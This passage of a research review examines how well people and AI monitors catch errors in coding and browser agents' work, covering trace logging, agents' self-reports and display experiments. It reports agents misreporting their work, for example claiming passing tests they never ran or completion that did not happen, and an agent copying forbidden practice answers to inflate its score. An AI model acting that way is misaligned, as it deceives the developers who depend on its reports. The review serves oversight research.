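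People who often delegated long tasks to AI did not catch measurably more defects than those who rarely did. Heavy use of agents may teach people little about silent defects because users, like the participants in the flight-simulation experiments, often never find out what they missed. Python skill did seem to matter. Beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

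### Judging a single line of code

Reading a whole program is slow, so some researchers have proposed that developers review something shorter, such as an assertion. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it is not. The developer would check that the assertion describes what they want, and the computer would check the program against it. The proposal depends on people being able to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

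In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, each saw ten functions with one AI-generated assertion per function and judged whether each assertion was correct. They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly.

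These figures give both of the rates needed to measure appropriate reliance. The two rates add up to about 123%, where guessing would give 100%. If programmers with these rates reviewed 100 assertions, ten of them wrong, they would reject about five of the wrong ones and 23 or 24 of the correct ones. The share of errors among the assertions they accepted would fall only from 10% to about 7%, and about five in six of their rejections would be mistaken.

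The averages hide large differences between functions. One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1], but the incorrect assertion expects [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the problem, while 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it. For a function about matching parentheses, 82% rejected the incorrect assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one. Programmers tended to accept both versions of the first assertion and reject both versions of the second, barely distinguishing correct assertions from incorrect ones. Too few people judged each version for precise estimates, but a general tendency to trust AI would not explain the second case.

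The programmers did much better when they could compare the assertion with the description item by item. One incorrect assertion left out the requirement that all the numbers be integers. Three-quarters of the programmers caught the omission, and 82% accepted the correct version.

Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging assertions. When the programmers decided an assertion was wrong, they often worked through an example on which it would fail, but in 14 of 18 cases they did this to confirm a suspicion they already had. Finding the billing error by testing required working through an example before suspecting anything. The programmers were wrong in seven of the 12 cases in which they relied partly on intuition.

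In the main experiment, even accurate comments explaining the assertions did not help. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required seemed to do harm. Programmers who saw them were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who saw no comment, although Kaufman and colleagues do not report that difference as statistically significant. The incomplete comments made people significantly more confident, at 4.25 compared with 3.99. An agent's closing message may carry a similar risk if it is accurate but incomplete, though experiments that change how an agent's work is shown test this more directly.

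Neither programming experience nor Python expertise predicted accuracy in this experiment, which seems to conflict with the result for Python skill in *Looks Fine to Me*. The tasks may have called on different abilities, since Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had to devise tests and repair code, while Kaufman and colleagues' participants only had to give a verdict. The difference in *Looks Fine to Me* could also be due to chance, since it compared only six beginners with seven advanced programmers.

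### How far seeded errors reflect daily work

Seeded errors let researchers count what reviewers miss and compare different conditions fairly, since people in each condition can review the same defects. Seeded errors are much less useful for estimating how many errors developers miss at work.

A third of the tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* contained a silent defect, and roughly half of the assertions in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment were wrong. Users have less reason to look for mistakes when an agent makes far fewer of them. Participants also knew that researchers were studying them, and those in the coding experiment wore eye-tracking glasses. These conditions probably made people more careful than they would be in their normal work.

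Other conditions probably made participants less careful or less able to catch mistakes. One said they would have checked more if the tasks had mattered. Participants had never seen the code before, while developers often know their own projects well enough to notice when something looks wrong. At work, a colleague's review or a later test may also catch what the first reviewer missed.

Task size also matters, because each experiment used single functions whose requirements fitted into a short description, while a real change may affect many files and depend on requirements that nobody has written down. The errors may also differ from those of current agents. Dissanayake and colleagues wrote their defects themselves, and Kaufman and colleagues' assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are years old. Approving commands is a different task from reviewing code, because a command can do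 damage even if the resulting code is correct.

The 39% detection rate could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in daily work. The finding about where people went wrong is more likely to carry over, because reviewers have to think of the right test in a project of any size. Dissanayake and colleagues recommend studying errors that agents make naturally in larger projects. A company could also plant errors in its own developers' review queue, with safeguards to remove them before release. The stakes would then be realistic, and the number of planted errors would be known.

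### The effort of checking

Someone who reviews agents' work all day also has to keep up the effort. Guangrui Fan and colleagues studied this in *When Help Hurts*, a paper presented at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction. According to the CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, 60 participants worked on three Python tasks. The researchers compared working without AI with three ways of using AI: suggestions inside the code, a chat window and a structured form of prompting. All three used the same model, so differences between them came from the interface.

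Fan and colleagues measured "verification load", the work of checking and repairing what the AI produces. Their index combines failed runs, the time before the code first compiles, repeated rewriting, pauses and switches between activities. AI assistance reduced participants' workload, made them faster and improved the correctness of their code. But their stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and verification load statistically explained part of the increase.

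The index counts pauses as a burden, but in *Looks Fine to Me*, people who caught defects spent more of their time not typing. A lower verification load could mean that an interface makes checking easier, or that people have stopped checking. To tell which, researchers would need to measure both the load and the share of seeded errors that people catch.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased workload when people were trying to understand existing code, whether the code was short or long and at every level of experience. It proposes that readers still have to understand the code themselves and now also have to compare the AI's account with their own. The two results are compatible if AI saves people work when it writes code for them but adds work when it explains code, because they then have to check the explanation. Reviewing an agent's work resembles the second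 case, because the code already exists and the reviewer has the agent's summary to check as well.

Fan and colleagues' experiment took place mostly in one session and excluded tools that could search a whole project. It can show fatigue building up over three tasks, but not whether developers adapt to the work over months.

### Whether AI assistance weakens the skills that review needs

If Python skill helps people catch defects, working with AI could gradually make them worse reviewers, as Mitchell and colleagues argue. Some of the best evidence is about people learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library new to all of them. A randomly chosen half worked with an AI assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

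The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test the ability to find and explain errors, the skill closest to what a reviewer needs. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learned by making mistakes. The median participant in that group ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, compared with one in the AI group.

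How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The four participants who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39%. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, close to the average without AI. The two who had the AI write the code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so more motivated learners may simply have asked better questions. Shen and Tamkin did not test an agent, but they expect agents to have a larger effect than their chat assistant because agents leave less for the person to do.

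The trial also shows that such comparisons are hard to run. In two pilots on another recruitment platform, between a quarter and a third of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. For the main study, Shen and Tamkin changed platforms and checked screen recordings. An experiment without such checks may underestimate the difference between people working with and without AI.

The quiz came immediately after the tasks, so it could not show whether the gap lasts. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students right after the session and again two days later. Those who had worked without AI remembered more both times, and the size of the gap did not change. Right after the session, 85% of them could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 48% of the students who had used ChatGPT. The students without AI also spent nearly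 twice as long on one task, which may partly explain why they remembered more.

Maintaining code is closer to a developer's job than taking a quiz. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a study by Sankaranarayanan in which people with unrestricted AI help built software as productively as people with more structured help. When both groups later had to maintain code without AI, the unrestricted group failed 77% of the tasks and the structured group failed 39%. This suggests that structure matters, but because the study compares two kinds of AI help, it does not show how either group would have done without ever using AI.

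All these studies concern what people learn or remember about new work. The evidence that experienced developers lose skills they already have is weaker. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But people who find puzzles harder may be more likely to ask for help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews randomised experiments in mathematics and reading in which people persisted less and performed worse immediately after brief AI assistance. It also cites a study that detected no later loss of skill, and concludes that the results so far do not establish a lasting loss.

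## What logs, dashboards and agents' own reports contain

After a run, even a skilled reviewer can judge an agent's work only from the available evidence, which is usually the work itself, the agent's own report and whatever the surrounding software recorded. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes that this software should automatically keep journals of agents' activity, and treats such transparency as a requirement for user trust. The framework is conceptual and offers no evidence that journals help people tell good work from bad. Whether journals can do so depends first on what they contain.

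### How an observability tool records a run

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for recording what software does, and observability tools such as Honeycomb build their displays from these records. The basic unit is a span, a timed record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* explains that each span has its own identifier and, unless it covers the whole run, the identifier of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to. Software uses these identifiers to arrange the spans in a tree.

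Suppose the agent that adds the like button calls its model four times and uses three tools. The tree would have one span for the whole run and seven below it:

| Span | Parent | Seconds | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Whole run (`invoke_agent`) | none | 96 | 60,000 | 2,500 |
| B. Model call (`chat`) | A | 10 | 12,000 | 300 |
| C. Read a file (`execute_tool`) | A | 1 | | |
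| D. Model call (`chat`) | A | 30 | 14,000 | 1,500 |
| E. Edit a file (`execute_tool`) | A | 1 | | |
| F. Model call (`chat`) | A | 8 | 16,000 | 200 |
| G. Run a shell command (`execute_tool`) | A | 35 | | |
| H. Model call for the closing message (`chat`) | A | 11 | 18,000 | 500 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token. The span for the whole run can also carry the model's name, the type of any error and a conversation identifier, according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. To draw its timeline of an agent's work, Honeycomb needs every span to carry that identifier, the agent's name and the type of operation.

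OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the details an agent passes to a tool and the result it gets back optional, so spans include them only if a developer turns them on. By default, the software also leaves out the user's messages and the model's replies, because they may be sensitive and take up a lot of storage. With these settings, span G would show that the agent ran a shell command for 35 seconds, but not whether the command ran the tests. A team that wants this information can record it in the span, or store it elsewhere under separate access controls and keep a reference to it.

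### What a dashboard can measure

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* defines measures of token use, duration and response speed. A tool can also count operations that ended in an error. For the like-button run, a dashboard would show a duration of 96 seconds and no errors. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, it would also show a cost of about 22 cents.

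"No errors" means only that no operation broke down. In OpenTelemetry, a span's status is "Unset" by default, which means the operation finished without an error. A developer can also explicitly mark it "Ok". If the agent's edit makes the button count two likes for a quick double click, span E will look the same as it would for a correct edit. A run with errors may still end well, because an agent can mistype a command, read the error message and try again. When tests fail, the shell that ran them may have worked perfectly, so whether the dashboard counts an error depends on how the developers set up the recording.

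A dashboard may also count interventions, such as rejected commands and interrupted runs. The standard metrics do not include interventions, so a company has to define its own count. If the number falls, the agent may be making fewer mistakes, or people may have stopped looking for them.

None of these measures shows whether the work was correct, but the conventions include a way to record that. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* describes an evaluation record containing a score, an explanation and a label such as "correct" or "incorrect". Software can link this record to the operation it evaluates. The company still has to supply the evaluator, which might be a set of tests, a person or another AI model, and a "correct" label on a dashboard is no more reliable than that evaluator.

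### How much of the work a self-report covers

Many developers read the agent's summary instead of the full trace, so omissions from the summary matter. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared self-reports with action logs in 5,851 real sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The sessions came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a growing collection of coding-agent sessions by developers who work in public code repositories and choose to install a logging tool. The tool links each session to the resulting code and records whether the agent or the person wrote each line. These volunteers may not be typical of developers, and 83% of the sessions used Claude Code.

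Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to split each self-report into separate claims. They then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, using fixed rules where possible and a language model for the rest. Omission is the share of actions that no claim matched:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim ÷ all actions in the log)

Average omission was 0.906, so the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions, or about one in eleven.

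The researchers also tested how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the report alone. A language model, rather than a person, read each report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading files, editing them or running commands. Compared with the logs, these lists had an average F1 score of 0.20. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a list is accurate and also covers most of the log.

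Any summary has to leave out most steps, and the low scores largely follow from the length of the reports. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, even if it said that the agent had updated 12 files, so a report with four claims could cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or 6.8%. Even if all four claims were correct, the report's F1 would be only 0.13. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich agree that a complete report would be as long as the log and argue that it still matters how much is missing and what, but their reply gives too little weight to the effect of length on the scores.

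Both measures also give every action equal weight. Only 0.3% of the logged actions matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A report could mention every deletion and skip the file-reading, or do the reverse, and its omission score would barely change. A developer would much prefer the report that mentioned the deletions.

The completeness of an agent's report was only weakly related to how the session had gone. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written. Such edits are a rough sign of trouble, since developers also rewrite working code and miss defects. Still, a developer could not treat an incomplete report as a warning that the work needed correcting.

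### Reports that follow the plan instead of the work

Agents often depart from their plans. In the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could identify a plan and compare it with the log, agents skipped an average of 28% of the planned steps. Skipping steps did not predict whether developers later changed the agent's code, and agents often have a good reason to change a plan after reading the code. However, a developer who approved the plan needs to know what the agent did instead.

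To test whether reports reflect such changes, the researchers reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types. They then calculated a repair index:

repair index = share of the report that fits the plan − share of the report that fits the log

An item fits if it belongs to the longest series of action types that appears in the same order in both sequences. Suppose an agent plans to read the code, edit it and run the tests. It only reads and edits, but it reports an edit and a test run. Both reported items fit the plan and only the edit fits the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A negative index means the report fits the log better than the plan.

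Reports resembled the plan more than the work (a positive index) in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions, and the median index was zero. The index rose as agents departed further from their plans (a correlation of 0.55), and in the sessions with the largest departures, reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan.

Part of this correlation follows from the formula. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, any part of the report that fits the plan also fits the log, so the index can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan. Even then, the report could follow the log, so the high values for abandoned plans are some evidence that reports tend to follow the plan even when the agent did not. The index is also coarse because each report contains only about four claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich add that the index does not establish that an agent intended to mislead or made a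 false claim about the result.

### Whether the claims are true

About a third of the claims in the self-reports concerned outcomes, such as a fixed bug or passing tests. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass," but it had never run the tests. The log contained 12 actions that read files or ran commands, and every command was a text search through the test files. Another agent reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code changes), but the log contained no command that would create one. Other claims were correct, including one that an agent had posted a review comment.

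These cases show that false reports occur, but the study does not establish how often. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim that their rules could not settle, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model classified 67% of these claims as supported, while the human check found support for only 36%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.185. Because of this result, the researchers drew no conclusions from their figure of 35.3% for unsupported claims across the whole collection.

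The 36% from the human check is not a substitute, because the researchers excluded claims that the rules had settled and chose the sample to cover the model's different verdicts, not to represent all claims. The failed check casts less doubt on the omission figure. The model erred in the agents' favor, so its matches would make reports look more complete than they were, although the rule of one action per claim would make them look less complete. The repair index depends on a separate step, in which a model extracted plans from agents' messages, and that step passed its check.

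Studies with set tasks suggest that well-known agents seldom invent a test run. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps where the researcher could read their tool calls. However, the researcher confirmed 13 exaggerated reports across the four agents in the study. Two of these described work as complete when it passed none of the hidden tests, which are run afterwards and never shown to the agent. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 combinations of model and agent software small projects in which a shortcut would look like finished work. Each combination had 12 runs, and most had no run in which the agent both took the shortcut and reported the job as done.

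Errors in agents' reports tend to favour the agent. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which agents had to build or improve other agents, found nine final reports that the record did not support, and all nine described the work as complete. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program produced the required output, but the final file differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion conflicted with the record. With so few reports, the true error rate for such admissions could still be above 10%, but a developer has more reason to believe an agent that reports a problem than one that reports success.

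### When the tests really did pass

An agent's truthful report that its tests passed may still be weak evidence that the work is correct, particularly if the agent chose or wrote the tests. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents add features to software in stages and checked each stage with hidden tests. Agents' own final tests passed in 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests. Across all stages, 50.4% passed the hidden tests, so a pass on the agent's own tests raised the chance of correct work by only about two percentage points. When the agent's tests passed but the previous stage had failed, the chance was 24.5%.

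A log that names the test file an agent ran gives a reviewer some evidence, though not proof, of whether the agent's change is correct. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first successful test in 893 runs by one model, Qwen3.6-27B. When the agent had run the file or module that contained the hidden tests, 72% of its changes were correct. When it had run other tests from the project, or only a script of its own, 60% were.

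### Using another model to find what needs checking

Few people will read a log with hundreds of entries, so developers may ask another AI model to read it and point out what a person should verify. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, call such a model a monitor and built a test for monitors named AgentMonBench. It has three parts with 100 cases each:

- **SpecGAP.** The researchers delete requirements from a task description. The monitor has to find choices in the finished code that the description no longer settles, such as how to score unanswered questions.
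- **SilentSwap.** The researchers change five behaviours in a working program so that they contradict its documentation. The existing tests still pass, so these are silent defects, and the monitor has to find them.
- **FeedbackTrace.** The monitor reads a real SWE-chat session up to the point where the user objected to something. It has to identify the decision behind the objection, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up.

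Two rounds of human review produced agreement on the correct answers for more than 92% of the items in each part.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether organising the evidence before the monitor judges it helps. Their method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, uses fixed rules to map the evidence. For a session, it puts each user request together with the agent's actions and replies, groups related items by task and keeps a link to the original record. For finished code, it connects related operations and presents them beside the matching parts of the documentation.

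The table gives average scores for eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Other AI models graded how well the monitors understood a decision, while fixed rules scored whether they found the right evidence.

| Part and task | Original material | Organised evidence | Best model, organised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: identify missing requirements | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| SpecGAP: find the relevant code | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
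| SilentSwap: explain what changed | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| SilentSwap: find the changed code | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace: identify the decision | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| FeedbackTrace: cite relevant evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Organising the evidence helped monitors find the right place more than it helped them understand what they found. The difference is clearest in SilentSwap, where the score for finding changed code rose by 0.15 and the score for explaining the change rose by only 0.03. The scores for understanding need some caution because models assigned them, and a model judged claims poorly in the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. Sun and colleagues averaged the verdicts of two models to reduce the risk of misjudgement.

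Even the best monitors in FeedbackTrace failed to cite any of the relevant evidence in 39 of the 100 sessions. Long records made the task harder. Three models that the researchers examined more closely cited relevant evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions, but in only 42% of the longest third. Organising the evidence raised the figure for the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points. Stronger models than the eight tested may do better.

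FeedbackTrace includes only decisions that users noticed and disliked. Every session contains one, so the scores do not measure how many false alarms a monitor would raise in ordinary work, where most decisions need no attention.

### Records that can support warranted trust

If an agent reports that its work is complete whether or not it is, people who rely on its closing message would trust it almost as much if it became less capable. Their trust therefore fails Jacovi and colleagues' test. The action log, which the agent does not write, is a better basis for trust, but only if it is complete and detailed enough. OpenTelemetry advises developers to manually add records of tool calls that automatic recording does not cover. Without those records, a missing entry may mean either that the agent did not act or that the software did not record the action.

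A reviewer checking a claim about an outcome needs a link to the action that verified it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that an interface could mark outcome claims that have no such action in the log. This would have exposed the "All tests pass" report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites similar advice from Tang and colleagues, who recommend linking status reports to the commands an agent ran, the changes it made and checks of the system's actual state.

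The link must lead to the result and to the version of the code that produced it. In the like-button run, the shell command in span G came after the edit in span E, so if the command ran the tests, it ran them on the final code. If the agent had edited the file again afterwards, the test result would apply to an older version, as in the report by GPT-5.6 Sol. Sun and colleagues describe another failure, in which checks of a connection to an outside service passed because they reused a saved response. After the researchers added their evidence tools and review instructions to Codex, the agent reported that nobody had tested the live connection. This was one of five selected cases, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

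Even a complete link proves only that particular tests passed, and tests the agent wrote may reflect the same misunderstanding as its code. A developer can reduce that risk by basing tests on the original request rather than the agent's code.

A company could also make its dashboards more useful by attaching the results of such tests to each run as evaluation records, adding defects that users discover later, and comparing agents on similar tasks. The dashboard would then contain the kind of track record that can support extrinsic trust. Without that information, it could show that one agent costs half as much as another, but not which makes more mistakes.

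## Experiments that change how an agent's work is shown

An accurate record is useful for oversight only if people can use it to tell good work from bad. Researchers can test this by showing people the same agent runs in two different ways, so any difference in people's judgements should come from the display. The experiments so far are small. Most measure how quickly people find information or how much they trust the agent, and few count the wrong results that people catch.

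In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used Magentic-UI, a system for supervising an agent that uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. They first watched people review work with the ordinary trace, then tried three shorter summaries, and finally built a new display around the most successful one.

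### What people missed in an ordinary trace

Magentic-UI's trace lists the planned steps, describes each action and links to screenshots of the browser. In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at the same time. It had to add a pizza to an online basket, save a cookery site's tuna appetisers to a file, and work out how much a family would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Participants could change the plan, take over the browser or try again.

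Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium price task. In the pizza error, the agent added only two items but the log listed three, and the participant believed the log. In most of the recipe errors, the agent did not scroll down to the appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible on the screen.

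In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. The aquarium also charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed wanted to handle this differently, for example by using the average or the weekend price. A reviewer therefore had to both find the agent's choices and decide which were acceptable.

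The figure of ten wrong results out of 12 combines the agent's mistakes with people's failures to notice or repair them, so it is not the rate at which people missed errors. The researchers had also chosen tasks on which the agent sometimes went wrong. People's behavior during the review is more informative. Many found the trace long and repetitive, so they looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed unlikely. People who review this way cannot catch a plausible amount of money based on an invented ticket price. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted the result anyway.

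### Three shorter summaries

In the second study, 12 people judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct. Eight of them had also taken part in the first study. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared three kinds of summary by hand. Every summary linked to screenshots with the relevant details highlighted, and participants could still open the full trace.

| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
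|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citations | A written justification with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | A checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, and the choices the agent had made | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The two rates add up to about 131% for the flowchart, 135% for the citations and 165% for the requirements and assumptions, where guessing would give 100%. By this measure, people were best at telling right answers from wrong ones with the summary of requirements and assumptions.

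The comparison is weaker than it looks, because each summary came with its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. The difference between 39% and 65% is nine versus 15 of 23 judgements, and it could also arise if the flowchart's two errors happened to be harder to spot. Dissanayake and colleagues found even larger differences between defects in their coding experiment. Participants also spent the most time with the requirements and assumptions and opened the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some of the improvement may have come from this extra checking.

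### A checklist that made people more confident

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight finished runs, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each run and could use the web freely.

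Accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgements) with the ordinary trace to 77.1% (37 of 48) with the new display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider this a meaningful improvement. Their averages for each type of judgement imply that the new display did not help participants catch more errors. Participants accepted 22 of the 24 correct answers with the ordinary trace and all 24 with the new display, but caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either one.

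Participants' confidence changed more. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.64 out of 7 with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the new display. When they accepted a correct answer, it was 5.05 with the ordinary trace and 4.71 with the new display. People using the ordinary trace were therefore less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the correct ones, a difference that disappeared with the new display. At work, such doubts might have led them to check the wrong answers again.

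The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly described as met still got a tick on the checklist. One participant said the ticks made the system seem completely certain. Ticks based on independent tests would be better evidence, but this experiment did not include any. A finished product would also need software to write the checklist, and that software could add its own mistakes.

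With only 24 wrong answers per display, the study could have missed a substantial effect. Even if all the judgements were independent, the results would be compatible with the new display raising or lowering the share of errors caught by up to about 28 percentage points. The increase in confidence is also uncertain. It comes from comparing 11 wrongly accepted answers with 11 others, and the margin of error extends from almost no effect to a very large one. Many participants used the web to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. People caught errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average compared with 271, but that difference could be due to chance.

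Participants in the study said the new display helped them get through large amounts of information, and they relied heavily on the list of requirements. The study is weak evidence that such checklists never help people find errors, but it is better evidence that designers cannot judge whether a display works by users' confidence or by how much they like it.

### Why a reasonable process persuades people

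When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. People also judge colleagues by their process, and an odd process is a good reason for suspicion. One participant caught an error because the agent had never checked whether the reviewer had a child, as the task required.

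A sensible process is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because many failed runs have one as well. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs that succeed and 80% of those that fail. The chance that a run with a reasonable process succeeded is:

(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.83

Seeing the process should therefore raise a reader's confidence only from 80% to 83%. If just 20% of failed runs looked reasonable, it would raise confidence to 95%. A flowchart's usefulness depends on how often the agent's mistakes would change it. In the aquarium task, the right method is to find the prices, add them up and compare the totals, whether the agent got the youth price from the website or guessed it.

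Supporting evidence can mislead in a similar way. A screenshot can show that a price appeared on a page, but not that the agent overlooked a better source or stopped searching too soon. One participant complained that citations let people check only the path the agent had taken. Others accepted the answer partly because it came with evidence, and some did not open all the screenshots.

These explanations support He and colleagues' suspicion that plausible plans misled the people in their experiment. They also show why a summary can't easily create intrinsic trust, which comes from seeing how a system reaches its result. The reader sees the method but not the detail that decided the outcome.

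Participants also used the process to find errors, and some felt lost when the checklist separated facts from the steps that had produced them, so removing the process does not solve the problem. The list of assumptions seems more promising. It shows that the agent treated the family as non-residents, which a reader can check or disagree with. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the hardest part of reviewing code was working out what might be wrong, and a list of assumptions helps directly with that. But the list can include only assumptions that its author has recognised, and some participants worried that a short list might mean details were missing.

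### Understanding a run and judging its result

Other displays have clearly helped people understand what an agent did. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a diagram. Each icon stands for an action, such as reading a file or running a command. Its size shows how long the action took, and failed actions appear in red. Twenty people with experience of coding agents looked at excerpts from ten real sessions, five as diagrams and five as the agent's ordinary terminal log. For each excerpt, they answered a multiple-choice question about what happened, where an error occurred or what caused it.

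Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with the diagrams, taking 44.0 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 99.7 seconds with the logs. Both differences are too large to attribute to chance. These results are stronger than any that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found, but they concern a different ability.

Someone can understand a run perfectly and still accept a wrong result. VibeTrace makes failed actions easy to find because the software already detects them, but a silent defect, such as the like button's double count, produces no red icon. Yan and colleagues did not ask participants whether the agent's final work was correct and did not measure their trust or confidence in it.

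Understanding a run can still help users decide how to handle a problem they already know about. In a separate study, eight experienced users tried VibeTrace on longer tasks and on their own projects. One had asked the agent to compare two technologies and present the results as a web page. The diagram showed three failures. The user saw that the agent had recovered from the first, a temporary limit on web searches, and traced the other two to the agent's lack of permission to write files. The diagram also helped a user who disliked the design of an app decide to restart the run from just before the agent began building it, which preserved the earlier work.

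Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, found a similar result with a dashboard for several agents. The dashboard shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office, and the user can open a desk to see that agent's activity, files, timings and terminal commands. Eight people used AgentGUI and an existing dashboard to answer questions about finished runs. Both dashboards contained the same kinds of information, so any benefit came from how AgentGUI arranged it.

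With AgentGUI, participants took an average of 90 seconds per question, compared with 145 on the older dashboard, and answered 93% correctly, compared with 80%. They also reported less mental effort and frustration. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in speed, because one participant scored 50% on the older dashboard, which lowered its average.

In one of the runs, the agent had to improve a set of instructions for answering medical exam questions. It copied the practice answers into the instructions, although the task forbade this, and scored 100% on the practice questions but only 42% on the real test. A participant might correctly answer questions about which files the agent wrote and how long each stage took without noticing that it had copied the answers. Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether participants would have accepted the agent's work.

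The AgentGUI study also did not test the dashboard's intended use, which is supervising several agents at work. Participants studied one finished run at a time. Faster lookup could raise fan-out, the number of agents one person can handle, but only if finding information takes up much of the review. AgentGUI can have a second AI model audit an agent's work and send it back. In a separate test, one audit raised a small model's completion rate from 44% to 78%, though the scoring program checked only whether the requested files existed.

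### A console that raised trust

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a console that focuses on the state of the user's applications instead of the agent's steps. If someone asks an agent to postpone a meeting by a day, the console shows the date the user wants, the date currently on the calendar and the details that must stay the same, such as a flight booking. A separate verifier, which runs on the same AI model as the agent but does not share its reasoning, checks the screen before the console marks the task as complete. The console also shows which actions the user can undo.

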